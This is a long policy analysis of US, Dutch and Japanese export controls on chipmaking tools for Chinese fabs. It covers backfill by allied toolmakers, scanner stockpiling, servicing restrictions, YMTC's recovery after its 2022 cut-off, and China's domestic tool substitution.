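After the United States cuts off a Chinese fab, machines can still reach it from other countries in two ways. A foreign company such as Tokyo Electron can sell its own machine, or an American company such as Lam Research or Applied Materials can ship one from a plant in a country such as Malaysia. The first kind of sale is mainly a matter for the foreign company's government, but BIS can do much more about the second.

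Rhodium Group reports a concern that American toolmakers had avoided the earlier rules through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia with non-American managers. The restrictions on US persons did not apply to those managers, and a machine built in Malaysia did not automatically count as an American export. The December 2024 rules closed much of this gap by basing controls on where the shipment starts and, for ordinary tools, where the parent company has its headquarters.

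| Seller and place of export | Advanced tool, any Chinese fab | Ordinary tool, fab marked with footnote 5 | Ordinary tool, Fab 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American company, United States | US licence | US licence | US licence if a letter covers it or the seller knows of the 7 nm line |
| American company, Malaysia | US licence | US licence | Depends on the machine's US content and the letter's terms |
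| Dutch or Japanese company, home country | Home country decides | No US licence under these rules | No US licence under these rules |
| Dutch or Japanese company, Malaysia | US licence | US licence for one class of tools only | No US licence under these rules |

The entries for Malaysia apply if it has no equivalent controls of its own. An American company's plant in Germany would be exempt from both rules because Germany is one of the 33 countries.

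The last column shows why McGuire wanted the April letters to cover overseas subsidiaries. Without a footnote 5 entry, BIS needs some other basis for jurisdiction over an ordinary machine that an American company builds in Malaysia for Fab 6, such as a large enough share of controlled American parts. Washington could fix this without any ally's help by giving Huali's owner a footnote 5 entry on the Entity List.

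### The allied case

Dutch ministers object mainly to Washington making the decision for them. In November 2026 Sjoerdsma told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" when responding to the MATCH Act, a US bill that would push allies to copy American controls (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, made the same point in Beijing that week, according to *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), from a Chinese state outlet with an obvious interest in the disagreement. The Dutch have adopted three rounds of their own controls, so they aren't simply refusing to restrict China.

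Dutch and Japanese ministers also have reason to resist the principle that a single chip can bring a machine under US law, even when they agree with the United States about the fab.

Evidence is another difficulty. BIS can act on a risk it assesses in private, while a Dutch minister who refuses a licence may have to defend the reasons in court. Allied governments also remember American claims they could not confirm. In June 2026 US officials told Bloomberg that ASML's EUV technology might have reached China despite the ban. ASML denied it, and Sjoerdsma said the Dutch government was not taking enforcement action then. The dispute was about diverted technology, not Hua Hong, but an allegation against a fab would raise the same problem. The public evidence that Huali is developing a 7 nm process comes mostly from anonymous sources, and Washington has published no finding of its own.

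Allied toolmakers would lose large sales, though this is currently the weakest part of the allied case. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, Quell reports, and Dutch chip companies joined a delegation to China that June while their government was protesting against the American bill (Xu, 2026, *Dutch semiconductor giants join delegation to China as US pushes curbs*). But ASML's quarterly profit more than doubled in a year to €5 billion because of demand for AI chips, and other customers would probably buy some of the machines that China could not. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that some of the five big toolmakers acknowledge that they don't need the Chinese market for long-term growth.

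Retaliation is harder to dismiss, since it can hit industries unrelated to chipmaking tools. On 3 July 2023, three days after the Netherlands published its first order, China announced export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals that electronics companies need. Beijing did not call this retaliation. The link was explicit in late 2025, when the Dutch government took emergency powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant. Carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended the Nexperia order within weeks. Rhodium Group argues that China uses such measures partly to discourage America's partners from matching US controls.

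An ally might also doubt that Washington will keep its own restrictions. The United States suspended its affiliates rule in a trade deal with China and eased its limits on Nvidia's chips. A country that banned sales to Hua Hong at Washington's request could face Chinese retaliation, only for Washington to give up its own restriction in a later deal.

### The American complaint

American toolmakers and their supporters in Congress see the same facts as unfair competition. When BIS bars Lam Research from supplying an etching machine, the fab still needs one, so it buys a comparable machine from Tokyo Electron, which has no legal duty to refuse. Engineers then tune the process to the new machine, which makes it costly to switch back. The fab also buys parts, repairs and later machines from the same supplier. So even if a ban lasts only a year, the American company can lose the customer for much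 longer.

A 7 nm line for 3,000 wafers a month needs roughly $0.7 billion of tools. If American companies would have supplied half of them, a unilateral US cut-off costs those companies about $350 million. If companies in allied countries supply all of those tools instead, they gain that $350 million, and the fab reaches the same capacity somewhat later. If allied governments join the cut-off, their companies lose both these replacement orders and the similar amount they were already selling. Allied governments therefore have a financial reason to wait, even if they share the American concern about the fab.

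McGuire told Congress that incomplete Dutch and Japanese controls help advanced Chinese fabs and shift market share away from American companies. FDD said that while Washington was tightening its own rules, ASML serviced machines already installed in China and Tokyo Electron sold key inputs to Chinese firms.

The complaint about backfill is strongest in etching and deposition, where Tokyo Electron competes directly with the American companies. It is weaker in inspection, where KLA is hard to replace. In lithography, American toolmakers lose nothing to backfill, because none of them makes a scanner that competes with ASML's. The complaint there is only that the Netherlands may still be supplying a fab that Washington wants to stop.

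Washington's choices also explain some of the gap. BIS acted against Hua Hong through private letters, so allies had no public finding to match, and it had not used a footnote 5 listing to cover the overseas plants of American companies. In 2024 it also chose to leave allied sales of ordinary tools to the allies. Removing their exemption would have given BIS a legal claim over those sales, but enforcing that claim would have meant threatening ASML and Tokyo Electron with penalties while Washington needed their governments' help on other matters.

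## How did earlier Chinese fabs get tools before controls reached them?

Earlier Chinese fabs seem to have bought most of their foreign tools lawfully. SMIC kept buying under American licences after BIS put it on the Entity List. Fabs linked to Huawei bought tools before BIS listed them. ASML and Tokyo Electron mostly didn't need American permission to supply SMIC or the Huawei-linked fabs. In 2024, two American toolmakers sold to companies that were restricted by February 2025, and about nine-tenths of those sales came before the restrictions applied.

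### SMIC

BIS listed SMIC in December 2020 but left most equipment to case-by-case review. Two toolmakers then applied for licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates, and the House Select Committee on the CCP obtained figures on their applications.

| Outcome | First toolmaker, 2021 to December 2024 | Second toolmaker, 2021 to September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 |
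| Returned without action | 32 | 13 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 |
| Total | 196 | 66 |

BIS approved 57% of these applications and denied 10%. The figures don't show how many machines SMIC received, or which ones. The committee thought the approved tools were very likely not advanced, so the approvals don't prove that BIS knowingly equipped a 7 nm line. But an ordinary etching machine licensed for 28 nm chips can also be used to make 7 nm chips.

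SMIC was making 7 nm chips by 2023. *Breakthroughs or Boasts*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes them to ASML machines that China had stockpiled before restrictions took effect. SMIC needed less foresight than "stockpiled" suggests. Huawei's phone with the 7 nm processor went on sale in late August 2023, days before the first Dutch controls on immersion scanners began, so SMIC had equipped that line while ASML could still sell it scanners without a Dutch licence.

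Until October 2022, SMIC could also do its most advanced work with machines that American companies built outside the United States. *Export controls effectively constrain China's advance in microchip production*, from the Danish research institute DIIS, cites industry contacts who said SMIC was getting such machines from South-East Asia. DIIS thought the October 2022 rule had ended this by restricting what Americans could do for advanced Chinese fabs. But two years later, Patel and colleagues wrote that Lam Research could still ship an advanced etching chamber to such a fab from Malaysia if no American took part.

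CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, judged that advanced Chinese fabs had probably acquired some of their equipment in violation of US controls. The committee made the same judgement in its recommendations, although it did not look for violations in its investigation or accuse any toolmaker of one.

### The linked buildings

In October 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that two SMIC fabs were joined by a bridge with an automated overhead track that could carry wafers between them. One fab made advanced chips and faced tight restrictions, while the other was supposed to make only older chips and could import many more tools.

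With such a link, SMIC would not have to move any machines. A wafer from the advanced line could cross the bridge, go through an etching machine in the other building and come back. The machine would still be at the address on its export papers, so an inspector who checked only its location would find nothing wrong.

The case that SMIC used the bridge this way is an inference from opportunity and motive. Patel and colleagues asked readers whether they really believed the two fabs shared nothing. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee, wrote to the Commerce Department that SMIC "could easily" use the bridge to transfer American technology.

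The accounts also disagree about the buildings. Patel and colleagues say only one was on the Entity List. Moolenaar described one building under a harsh licensing policy and another under a laxer one, and his description fits SMIC's 2020 listing better. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers fire back at government's chip sanctions against China* identifies the buildings as SN1, SMIC's leading-edge fab in Shanghai, and Fab 1, an older fab that uses 200 mm wafers. If so, the bridge would be much less useful, because advanced fabs use 300 mm wafers and most critical tools handle only that size. But Patel and colleagues describe a fab that could import leading-edge tools, which doesn't sound like a 200 mm fab.

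BIS did not need proof of sharing to adopt its December 2024 rule on connected buildings. This was sensible because outsiders could hardly have obtained such proof.

Moolenaar also argued that the licence exception BIS created that month for restricted fabs treated similar fabs inconsistently. SMIC's Beijing operation, which makes chips no more advanced than 28 nm, faced strict denial policies, while SMIC Shanghai, home of its most advanced fab, could still buy some equipment. Among the companies linked to Huawei, SiEn faced strict terms, but SwaySure and Pengxinxu could still get certain American technologies. The new rules did not affect CXMT, China's main maker of DRAM memory.

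His complaint about SMIC Shanghai is the weaker one because, as Tom's Hardware pointed out, the lenient terms covered only 200 mm equipment. That caveat doesn't apply to SwaySure and Pengxinxu. If they belong to the same network as SiEn, as the committee believes, a tool that BIS refuses to one member could go to another.

### The fabs around Huawei

Since US controls cut off Huawei's direct access to foreign chipmakers, it has helped build up a group of Chinese fabs. Patel and colleagues say Huawei controls these fabs, but it often owns them only indirectly or not at all. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, an investment company owned by the city of Shenzhen owns three of them, Pengxinwei (PXW), Pengxinxu and SwaySure, as well as the toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei has denied any affiliation with SiCarrier (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*).

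BIS listed PXW in December 2022 but did not list Pengxinxu and SwaySure until December 2024. In the meantime, sellers could supply the two unlisted companies with ordinary tools unless they knew of a restricted use. The later affiliates rule alone would not have restricted these sales, because it does not cover a listed company's sister companies.

Some unlisted firms also had sites close to those of listed ones. Pengjin, a start-up that works with the semiconductor gallium nitride, was building a cleanroom across the street from PXW. Pensun, another unlisted company, had a new fab next to one of SMIC's in Shenzhen.

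Patel and colleagues estimated that the Huawei network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. The network had spent almost nothing in 2022. The 2024 estimate was 27% higher than the previous year's spending, which implies about $5.7 billion in 2023.

The network bought roughly $13 billion of tools over the two years. At the 2019 price of about $1 billion per 10,000 wafers of monthly capacity, that would equip 28 nm lines to make about 130,000 wafers a month. The real capacity is probably lower, because prices have risen and the network was also buying tools for other kinds of chips. Still, the largest group of listings, in December 2024, came after two years of heavy buying.

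The evidence for the different parts of this account varies in strength.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Unlisted fabs stand beside listed ones | Satellite images |
| PXW, Pengxinxu and SwaySure have a common owner | The committee's account of company ownership |
| All five big toolmakers had Pengxinxu, SwaySure and SiEn as major customers | Information from the toolmakers |
| The network spent $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024 | An estimate made before the year had ended |
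| Neighbouring fabs share tools | Inference from location and shared interests |

Satellite images alone can't show that tools moved between listed and unlisted fabs. Chinese cities group chip companies in industrial parks, where they share suppliers and infrastructure, so some listed and unlisted fabs would be neighbours even if nobody intended to evade controls. Common ownership makes sharing tools more likely, but it isn't evidence that a particular machine moved.

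The customer data is better evidence for the main policy problem because it shows that companies were already major buyers by the time BIS considered them dangerous enough to list. This is true whether or not any of them passed a tool to a neighbour.

### What the toolmakers' sales show

The House Select Committee on the CCP spent 11 months on its investigation. All five toolmakers cooperated and supplied sales figures for their 2022 to 2024 financial years and part of 2025. The committee showed each company a summary of the relevant findings and invited comments. It assumed the companies' figures were accurate, and its totals combine financial years that end in different months.

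Chinese customers spent $38 billion on the five toolmakers' products and services in 2024, which was 66% more than in 2022 and 39% of the toolmakers' combined revenue. The committee's percentages imply that Chinese customers spent about $23 billion in 2022, or 25% of the total. Over the same two years, the toolmakers' revenue from the rest of the world fell from roughly $69 billion to $60 billion, so China's share rose partly because other customers were buying less.

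The committee also compared two ways of counting sales to restricted companies. One counts sales to every company that was on a restricted list by February 2025, even if the company was added after the sale. The other counts only sales to companies that were already on a list when they bought.

| Share of worldwide revenue, 2024 | Two American toolmakers | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|
| Customers restricted by February 2025 | 20% | 19% |
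| Customers already restricted when they bought | 2% | 9% |

The difference is the clearest available measure of the sales that late listings fail to stop. For the two American companies, it was 18% of their revenue in a single year. Most of their sales to a customer seem to have stopped once the United States restricted it, but by then the customer could have bought much of what it needed.

The table probably overstates the delay caused by the Entity List. The committee's definition of "restricted" also includes companies on a Defense Department list of Chinese military companies and a Treasury list that limits investment, neither of which bars exports. For example, CXMT counts as restricted but was not on the Entity List.

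From 2023 to 2024, Lam Research's sales to customers that were already restricted fell by $900 million, while its sales to customers restricted only later rose by $2 billion. The committee suggested that Lam may have redirected sales to companies that were taking over the work of restricted ones. The figures fit that explanation, but they would also fit if new fabs had placed their first large orders in 2024. The committee did not accuse Lam of breaking any law.

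ASML and Tokyo Electron could legally sell to customers that were already restricted, and their combined revenue from those customers more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while the three American companies' fell by 56%. In 2024 the American companies sold $786 million to such customers, compared with $1.23 billion for Tokyo Electron and $2.98 billion for ASML.

These figures, which American toolmakers can cite as evidence of backfill, are weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the lists of restricted companies grew during the period. When BIS listed the memory maker YMTC in December 2022, a foreign toolmaker's existing sales to YMTC became sales to a restricted company, even if they didn't increase. ASML's scanner sales weren't backfill either.

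### Did buyers stock up before the bans?

ASML's sales to China rose sharply as governments tightened the rules. The committee gives China's share of ASML's lithography sales each year, by number of machines.

| Type | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion scanners | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry scanners | 36% | 52% | 64% |

Monthly trade data could better test whether buyers were rushing to beat a deadline, since imports should then peak just before it and drop afterwards. The 2023 deadlines were 23 July for Japanese tools and 1 September for Dutch ones, or the end of the year for ASML's best immersion scanners. In the Centre for European Reform's *China's soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit*, the economist Sander Tordoir attributed a surge in Chinese imports from the Netherlands "over the past few months" to buying before the restrictions. ASML machines cost tens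 of millions of euros each, so a few of them can noticeably change a month's trade figures.

The timing supports Tordoir's explanation but doesn't prove it. Customs data records when a machine crosses the border, not when the customer ordered it. With the 14-month wait of 2021, a scanner that arrived in October 2023 would have been ordered in August 2022, before the first broad US rule. Some of the surge may have come from old orders, or from ASML delivering early at its customers' request. The evidence for a rush before Japan's controls took effect on 23 July is even weaker, because annual sales figures combine the months before and after that date.

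China's share of dry scanners, which the Dutch controls don't cover, also nearly doubled. This suggests that much of the growth came from ordinary fab construction or weaker demand elsewhere rather than the threat of a ban. But China's share of immersion scanners rose much faster, from 26% to 70%, and fear of controls plausibly explains at least part of the difference. The comparison is imperfect because a cautious buyer might have stocked up on dry scanners too.

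Chinese companies also changed which models they bought as the rules changed. Their orders for ASML's newest immersion scanners dropped to zero in 2024, after the Dutch ban, while their orders for the older NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. They were presumably replacing the models they could no longer buy, and may also have expected restrictions on the NXT:1980i, which came in September 2024.

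The Center for Technology & Statecraft (CTS), which wants a complete ban on selling immersion scanners to China, has tried to count those that Chinese-owned companies have imported since 2012. *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (Shilov, 2026) reported CTS's total of 343, including 270 capable of making 7 nm chips. All 270 are NXT:1980i machines, according to *Liczby nie kłamią. Chiny zrobiły zapasy przed sankcjami* (Banasiak, 2026). CTS did not confirm that all 343 scanners were still running.

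CTS estimates that Chinese companies bought 90 NXT:1980i scanners in 2024 and 89 in 2025, for more than €11.6 billion. WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026) notes that ASML's published figures are not detailed enough to verify this. ASML sold 129 immersion scanners worldwide in 2024, and the committee's figure of 70% for China also gives about 90. CTS could have used the committee's percentage, so the match may not be independent confirmation. The committee's figure should also include sales to foreign-owned fabs in China, so the CTS estimate for Chinese companies may be slightly high.

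If the 2025 figure is roughly right, Chinese companies bought almost as many NXT:1980i scanners that year as in 2024, even though the Dutch licence requirement introduced in September 2024 applied throughout. The Dutch government must have approved most of those exports. The requirement was evidently not a cut-off for most buyers, which complicates the idea that they were rushing to beat a deadline. They may still have feared a stricter rule later.

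Sales did fall in 2026. China's share of ASML's system sales was 41% in 2024 and 33% in 2025, then dropped to 19% in the first quarter of 2026 and 14% in the second, according to Banasiak. Strong demand for AI chips elsewhere explains some of the drop in share. But Briefly's *ASML shrugs off China slump with faith in AI chip demand* reports that ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, had also predicted a significant fall in the value of its Chinese sales. If customers had bought early, one would expect sales to fall after two very strong years, but the fall could also mean that they had finished a round of construction.

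### How much of it was for ordinary chips?

The main rival explanation is that China was mostly building fabs for older chips. American Affairs, a US policy journal, argues that Chinese companies will keep expanding production of these chips because most domestic demand is for them. Immersion scanners are normal equipment for 28 nm lines, so buying one does not by itself indicate a 7 nm project.

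The House Select Committee on the CCP gives good evidence for this view, although it wants much stricter controls. It found that China's capacity for advanced logic chips had grown only a little since 2020, while its share of older chips kept rising. If most of the new tools had gone to 7 nm lines, advanced capacity should have grown much faster. Memory makers also bought many of the scanners. CTS lists the three largest buyers as SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC.

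Fab 6 can be used to estimate roughly how much ordinary production the recent purchases could support. It had 7 lithography machines of all kinds for its first 10,000 wafers a month at 28 nm. At that ratio, the 179 scanners that CTS counts for 2024 and 2025 could support over 250,000 wafers a month, or more than six fabs of Fab 6's full planned size. The true capacity would be higher, because some of Fab 6's machines were probably dry scanners. That is a lot of new capacity for two years, even with memory fabs taking a large part of it, so some of the scanners may have had no immediate use.

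Most of the buying was therefore probably for ordinary chips and memory, with some done early for fear of controls. These proportions hardly matter for a small 7 nm line. Even if such a line needs 8 scanners for every 10,000 wafers a month, 3,000 wafers a month would take only three, about 1% of China's NXT:1980i fleet. A company could take those from an existing fab even if it had bought all its scanners for 28 nm production. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that SMIC and Huawei are acquiring older immersion scanners and repurposing them for advanced chips.

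### The three-year reserve

Reports in September 2026 that Chinese chipmakers had a three-year supply of ASML machines go back to a single *Financial Times* article by Eleanor Olcott and Zijing Wu, who cited several people familiar with the matter. Stanciuc wrote that her outlet had not independently verified the article. According to *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, the original claim was that CXMT and YMTC had bought enough DUV machines to secure their expansion for the next three years.

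The figure describes how long the machines should last if the two companies expand at the planned speed. At half that speed, the same machines would last six years. The figure also covers only lithography, so a ban on other tools could stop the expansion much sooner.

The claim doesn't cover SMIC or Hua Hong, so we can't tell from it whether Huali has spare scanners for Fab 6. It could still matter for Chinese AI chips if memory limits their output. CXMT plans to make more of the high-bandwidth memory those chips need, and if the claim is right, a new ban on scanners would take about three years to slow it down.

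## What does a cut-off still achieve once the tools are installed?

A late cut-off mainly stops a fab from expanding and slows its move to newer chips, but it rarely stops machines already running. The best evidence comes from the memory maker YMTC, which lost its American suppliers in October 2022. It kept producing, but it needed about four years to prepare a new fab with mostly Chinese tools. A 7 nm line would probably be disrupted more if it also lost Dutch and Japanese support, because no Chinese company can yet replace its scanners.

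### What an installed machine needs

Chipmaking tools wear out. In an etching machine, the reactive gas that cuts the wafer also erodes the inside of the chamber, so the fab has to replace some parts regularly. Scanners drift out of alignment and their lasers age. After a repair, engineers have to recalibrate the machine, often with the maker's own software. A fab's staff can do much of the routine work, but they usually call the maker's field engineers for unusual faults and major repairs.

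ASML has employees inside its Chinese customers' fabs, as its finance chief confirmed in an earnings call reported by TrendForce. Servicing has brought the company about $5.7 billion, or 27% of its revenue at the time, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML Faces Even Stricter Dutch and U.S. Controls*.

US rules already restrict most of this help for American tools in advanced Chinese-owned fabs. Section 744.23 covers spare parts and software as well as whole machines, and section 744.6 restricts servicing by Americans. The limits on allied companies are looser. Dutch and Japanese specialists can still service tools installed at advanced Chinese fabs, according to Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools*.

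The Dutch government has some power over servicing. In 2024 it considered not renewing ASML's licences to repair advanced machines in China and supply parts for them, Evertiq reported, citing Bloomberg. The licences were due to expire at the end of that year. American legislators were still proposing a general ban on servicing in 2026, so the Dutch government had apparently not imposed one.

According to TrendForce, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, has argued against a ban, saying that Chinese companies would learn to maintain the machines themselves and that sensitive information could leak. ASML would lose money from a ban, but a ban would also send home the field engineers, who may be the first outsiders to notice a conversion to 7 nm.

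### How quickly output falls without support

No company or government has published a measured rate of decline. In 2024 Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* suggested that ASML's machines in China "may become inoperable by 2025" without maintenance and new parts. This was a journalist's guess and was never tested. SMIC was still relying on ASML systems in September 2026, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China’s DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

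The effect of a cut-off depends heavily on the failure rate. This table illustrates this with invented rates for a fab that loses a fixed share of its machines each year and can neither repair nor replace them.

| Machines lost each year | Still working after 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% | 81% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 66% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 41% |

A small line could do much worse than these averages. If a 7 nm line that processes 3,000 wafers a month has three scanners, it loses a third of its lithography capacity when one fails permanently. Fab 6 would have about 28 lithography machines at its full planned size if it kept its early ratio of machines to wafers. Losing one would reduce its lithography capacity by less than 4%, and it could strip the failed machine for parts.

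Chinese fabs have been preparing for a servicing ban by using third-party engineers and grey-market parts to keep older ASML machines running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The NXT:1980i is the easiest model to support this way because China has many that could be stripped for parts. But taking a machine apart is risky. TrendForce relays an unconfirmed report that a Chinese attempt to reverse-engineer an ASML machine went wrong.

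### YMTC after October 2022

YMTC makes NAND flash, the memory that stores data in phones and solid-state drives. American suppliers provided roughly half of its fab equipment before the 2022 restrictions, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The US rules of October 2022 treated NAND with 128 or more layers of memory cells as advanced, which covered YMTC's newer products.

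Two forecasts from the time of the cut-off now look too pessimistic about YMTC. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* warned that the company would eventually have to reduce or even end production if its own engineers could not install and repair tools. eeNews Europe expected the restrictions to keep YMTC and CXMT from becoming competitive in memory.

| Date | What happened at YMTC |
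|---|---|
| October 2022 | American toolmakers stop supplying and servicing its fabs |
| December 2022 | BIS adds it to the Entity List |
| 2023 | It works with Chinese toolmakers to replace parts in its Lam Research machines |
| September 2024 | Chinese machines handle more of the major steps, but it still relies on key ASML and Lam tools |
| First quarter of 2026 | Revenue exceeds 20 billion yuan, more than double a year earlier |
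| Late 2026 | Its third fab is due to start, with over half its tools from Chinese suppliers |
| 2027 | The third fab is due to reach 50,000 wafers a month |

The 2023 entry comes from the South China Morning Post, which cited two people familiar with the work. The 2024 entry comes from TechNode (2024). Jiemian News' *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens* attributes the revenue figure to an industry source. Three people told Reuters about the plans for the third fab, and Tom's Hardware relayed the report.

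YMTC's first two fabs now process a combined 200,000 wafers a month. If its American machines had failed at 20% a year without repair or replacement, only about two-fifths would still have been working after four years. YMTC must have found enough parts, repairs and substitutes to lose machines much more slowly than that.

The case is a weaker guide to a full cut-off because YMTC could still buy scanners from ASML and became one of China's largest buyers of them. Whether YMTC could get them serviced is less clear. In October 2022 ASML told its employees in the United States to stop servicing Chinese customers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Due to Biden's Export Controls... US Semiconductor Equipment Companies Begin Halting Support*. ASML's Dutch engineers could still help under that order. But TechInsights, as quoted by 3DTested, says multinational toolmakers stopped all servicing at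 YMTC's site in Wuhan. If TechInsights is right, YMTC ran its foreign machines without their makers' help for some time, which would make its recovery more impressive.

NAND also suits Chinese toolmakers better than 7 nm logic does. A NAND maker improves its chips mainly by stacking more layers, which depends on etching and deposition. A logic chipmaker depends more on its scanners, because it has to print finer patterns and align them more precisely.

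### Expansion, yield, new generations and cost

The clearest effect on YMTC was that it could not expand. TechInsights blamed YMTC's slower market-share growth mainly on a lack of deposition and etching tools, which it needed to upgrade its lines or build new ones. This effect lasted for years but is now fading. Li and Tsai report in *Sanctioned YMTC fast-tracks Wuhan Phase III NAND fab* that the third fab's first 50,000 wafers a month will increase YMTC's capacity by a quarter, and that the company has brought the start of production forward by about a year.

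The evidence on yield is disputed. Tom's Hardware's *China's 3D NAND leader YMTC gradually switching to homegrown chipmaking tools*, citing Bloomberg and TechInsights, reports that a YMTC chip made with Chinese tools had 70 fewer layers than an earlier version, largely because of defects. If the earlier version was YMTC's 232-layer chip, that is a 30% reduction, and each wafer would store roughly 30% less data if nothing else changed. YMTC told Bloomberg that the number of layers had nothing to do with the yield of any particular equipment. It has a commercial reason to say so, but a chipmaker can also change its design for reasons unrelated to yield.

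A cut-off can delay the next process generation even if the current one runs normally. TechInsights expected YMTC to take longer to bring new processes into mass production because research engineers would have to adjust the production tools themselves, leaving them less time to develop the following one. This could be a serious problem for Huali, which has to get a new 7 nm process working while its American suppliers are barred from helping.

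Costs are the hardest effect to measure. A fab pays more when it buys scarce parts from brokers, qualifies unfamiliar machines and throws away more chips. But Nordqvist (2026) reports in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge* that YMTC's parent company could still apply to raise that sum, mostly to upgrade its production lines. Memory prices had risen sharply, so YMTC could afford some inefficiency. Huali may be in a similar position, because Chinese AI chip designers have few other fabs that can make their chips.

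### Which tools Chinese suppliers can replace

Chinese fabs bought 35% of their equipment from domestic suppliers in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's survey of toolmakers. The share varies widely by type of tool.

| Tool type | Domestic share of purchases, 2025 | What Chinese fabs still import |
|---|---|---|
| Etching and deposition | Over 40% | Machines for some critical steps |
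| Inspection and measurement | 25% | Most machines |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging | Immersion scanners for volume production |

These shares cover fabs of every generation, so they overstate what a 7 nm line could replace. They also partly reflect official pressure. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required fabs that add capacity to buy at least half their equipment from Chinese suppliers. YMTC has the highest overall domestic share of any Chinese fab, at about 45%, according to Tom's Hardware.

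**Etching and deposition.** YMTC's experience shows that Chinese machines can work in volume production. AMEC supplies etching machines, Piotech supplies deposition machines, and Naura supplies both. Naura rose from eighth in the world by sales in 2022 to fifth in 2025, according to China Daily's *Three Chinese firms enter world semiconductor industry top 20* (2026). A 7 nm line cut off from Lam Research and Applied Materials could probably use Chinese machines for its less demanding steps.

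Inspection and coating tools are harder to replace. SiCarrier, which reportedly supported Huali's 7 nm research, showed around 30 tools at a trade fair in March 2025, including measuring, etching and deposition machines. By that September, it reportedly had more than 10 billion yuan ($1.5 billion) of orders. Neither the display nor the orders establish that the machines work at 7 nm. Kingsemi has placed coating and developing machines in Chinese fabs, but Tokyo Electron still dominates this category.

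Chinese immersion lithography scanners have reached validation, the test-wafer stage between delivery and volume production. Volume production would require them to run reliably for months.

DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that the state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna had delivered its first five lithography machines. A day earlier, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times had described delivery as a plan for 2026. In September the *Financial Times* reported a higher target of 12 machines by the end of the year from Yuliangsheng, which is part-owned by SiCarrier. Aishengna has absorbed Yuliangsheng's team, so the two targets are probably for the same programme, and adding them together would risk double-counting.

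SMIC and Huawei are testing the new scanner on simpler chips than the AI chips it is meant for. Its makers have published no figures for speed or alignment. Tom's Hardware compares it to an ASML model from 2008 and expects SMIC to need a redesigned scanner and several more years to go below 10 nm. Even 12 machines would be few compared with the 95 DUV systems China imported in 2025, a count relayed by TrendForce.

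Forecasts of when China will produce these scanners at scale vary widely. The bank UBS expects high-volume production in two to five years, while the AI Futures Project's June 2026 forecast gave the mid-2030s. The July news of a handful of test machines doesn't contradict the mid-2030s forecast, which was about commercial scale, though the ChinaTechNews article *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) treated it as an embarrassment for that forecast. Tom's Hardware gives 2038 for the first viable Chinese scanner capable of 7 nm.

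The new scanners also depend on imports. Delays at Japanese component suppliers limited production in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. TrendForce, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from Germany's Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The lenses may have come from the second-hand market. Japan's Gigaphoton and ASML's subsidiary Cymer dominate the market for light sources, though Huawei is backing a Chinese rival. Governments could therefore slow China's scanner production by controlling components.

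### Have the controls held China back or helped its toolmakers?

On one reading, the controls have kept China years behind. Fouquet says the ban on EUV machines will leave China's chip industry 10 to 15 years behind. In 2024, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the existing controls effective, although they wanted stronger enforcement. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says that as a result China has less computing power than the United States and its allies, and that its quality is lower.

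This is good evidence that export controls work in general, but weaker evidence that late ones do. No Chinese fab ever had an EUV machine to maintain or copy, whereas the older immersion scanners arrived in time for SMIC to make 7 nm chips with them.

On the opposite reading, the controls have helped Chinese toolmakers by giving them customers. A fab that can buy from Lam Research has little reason to spend a year testing an unproven Chinese machine. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls "clearly accelerated" China's push for self-reliance. Another CSIS paper, *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, explains that they gave companies that had been less committed to replacing American technology a reason to invest in substitutes.

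TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* brought this view wide attention in September 2026. The article relays a *South China Morning Post* report on Morgan Stanley's classification of 229 companies that listed on Shanghai's STAR Market between 2022 and 2026. About one in five of the 2026 listings targeted a technology that China depends on other countries for, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022. Of the 21 such companies in 2026, 19 were closely tied to chips.

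This method can show that investors and regulators are directing more money towards these technologies, but not whether the companies' products work, how many they sell or what would have happened without controls. A company's listing date also depends on market conditions and official approval. The sample is uneven across years. If 21 companies made up a fifth of the 2026 listings, that year accounts for about 105 of the 229. TechRadar goes well beyond this evidence when it suggests that China might no longer need American hardware if restrictions ended overnight.

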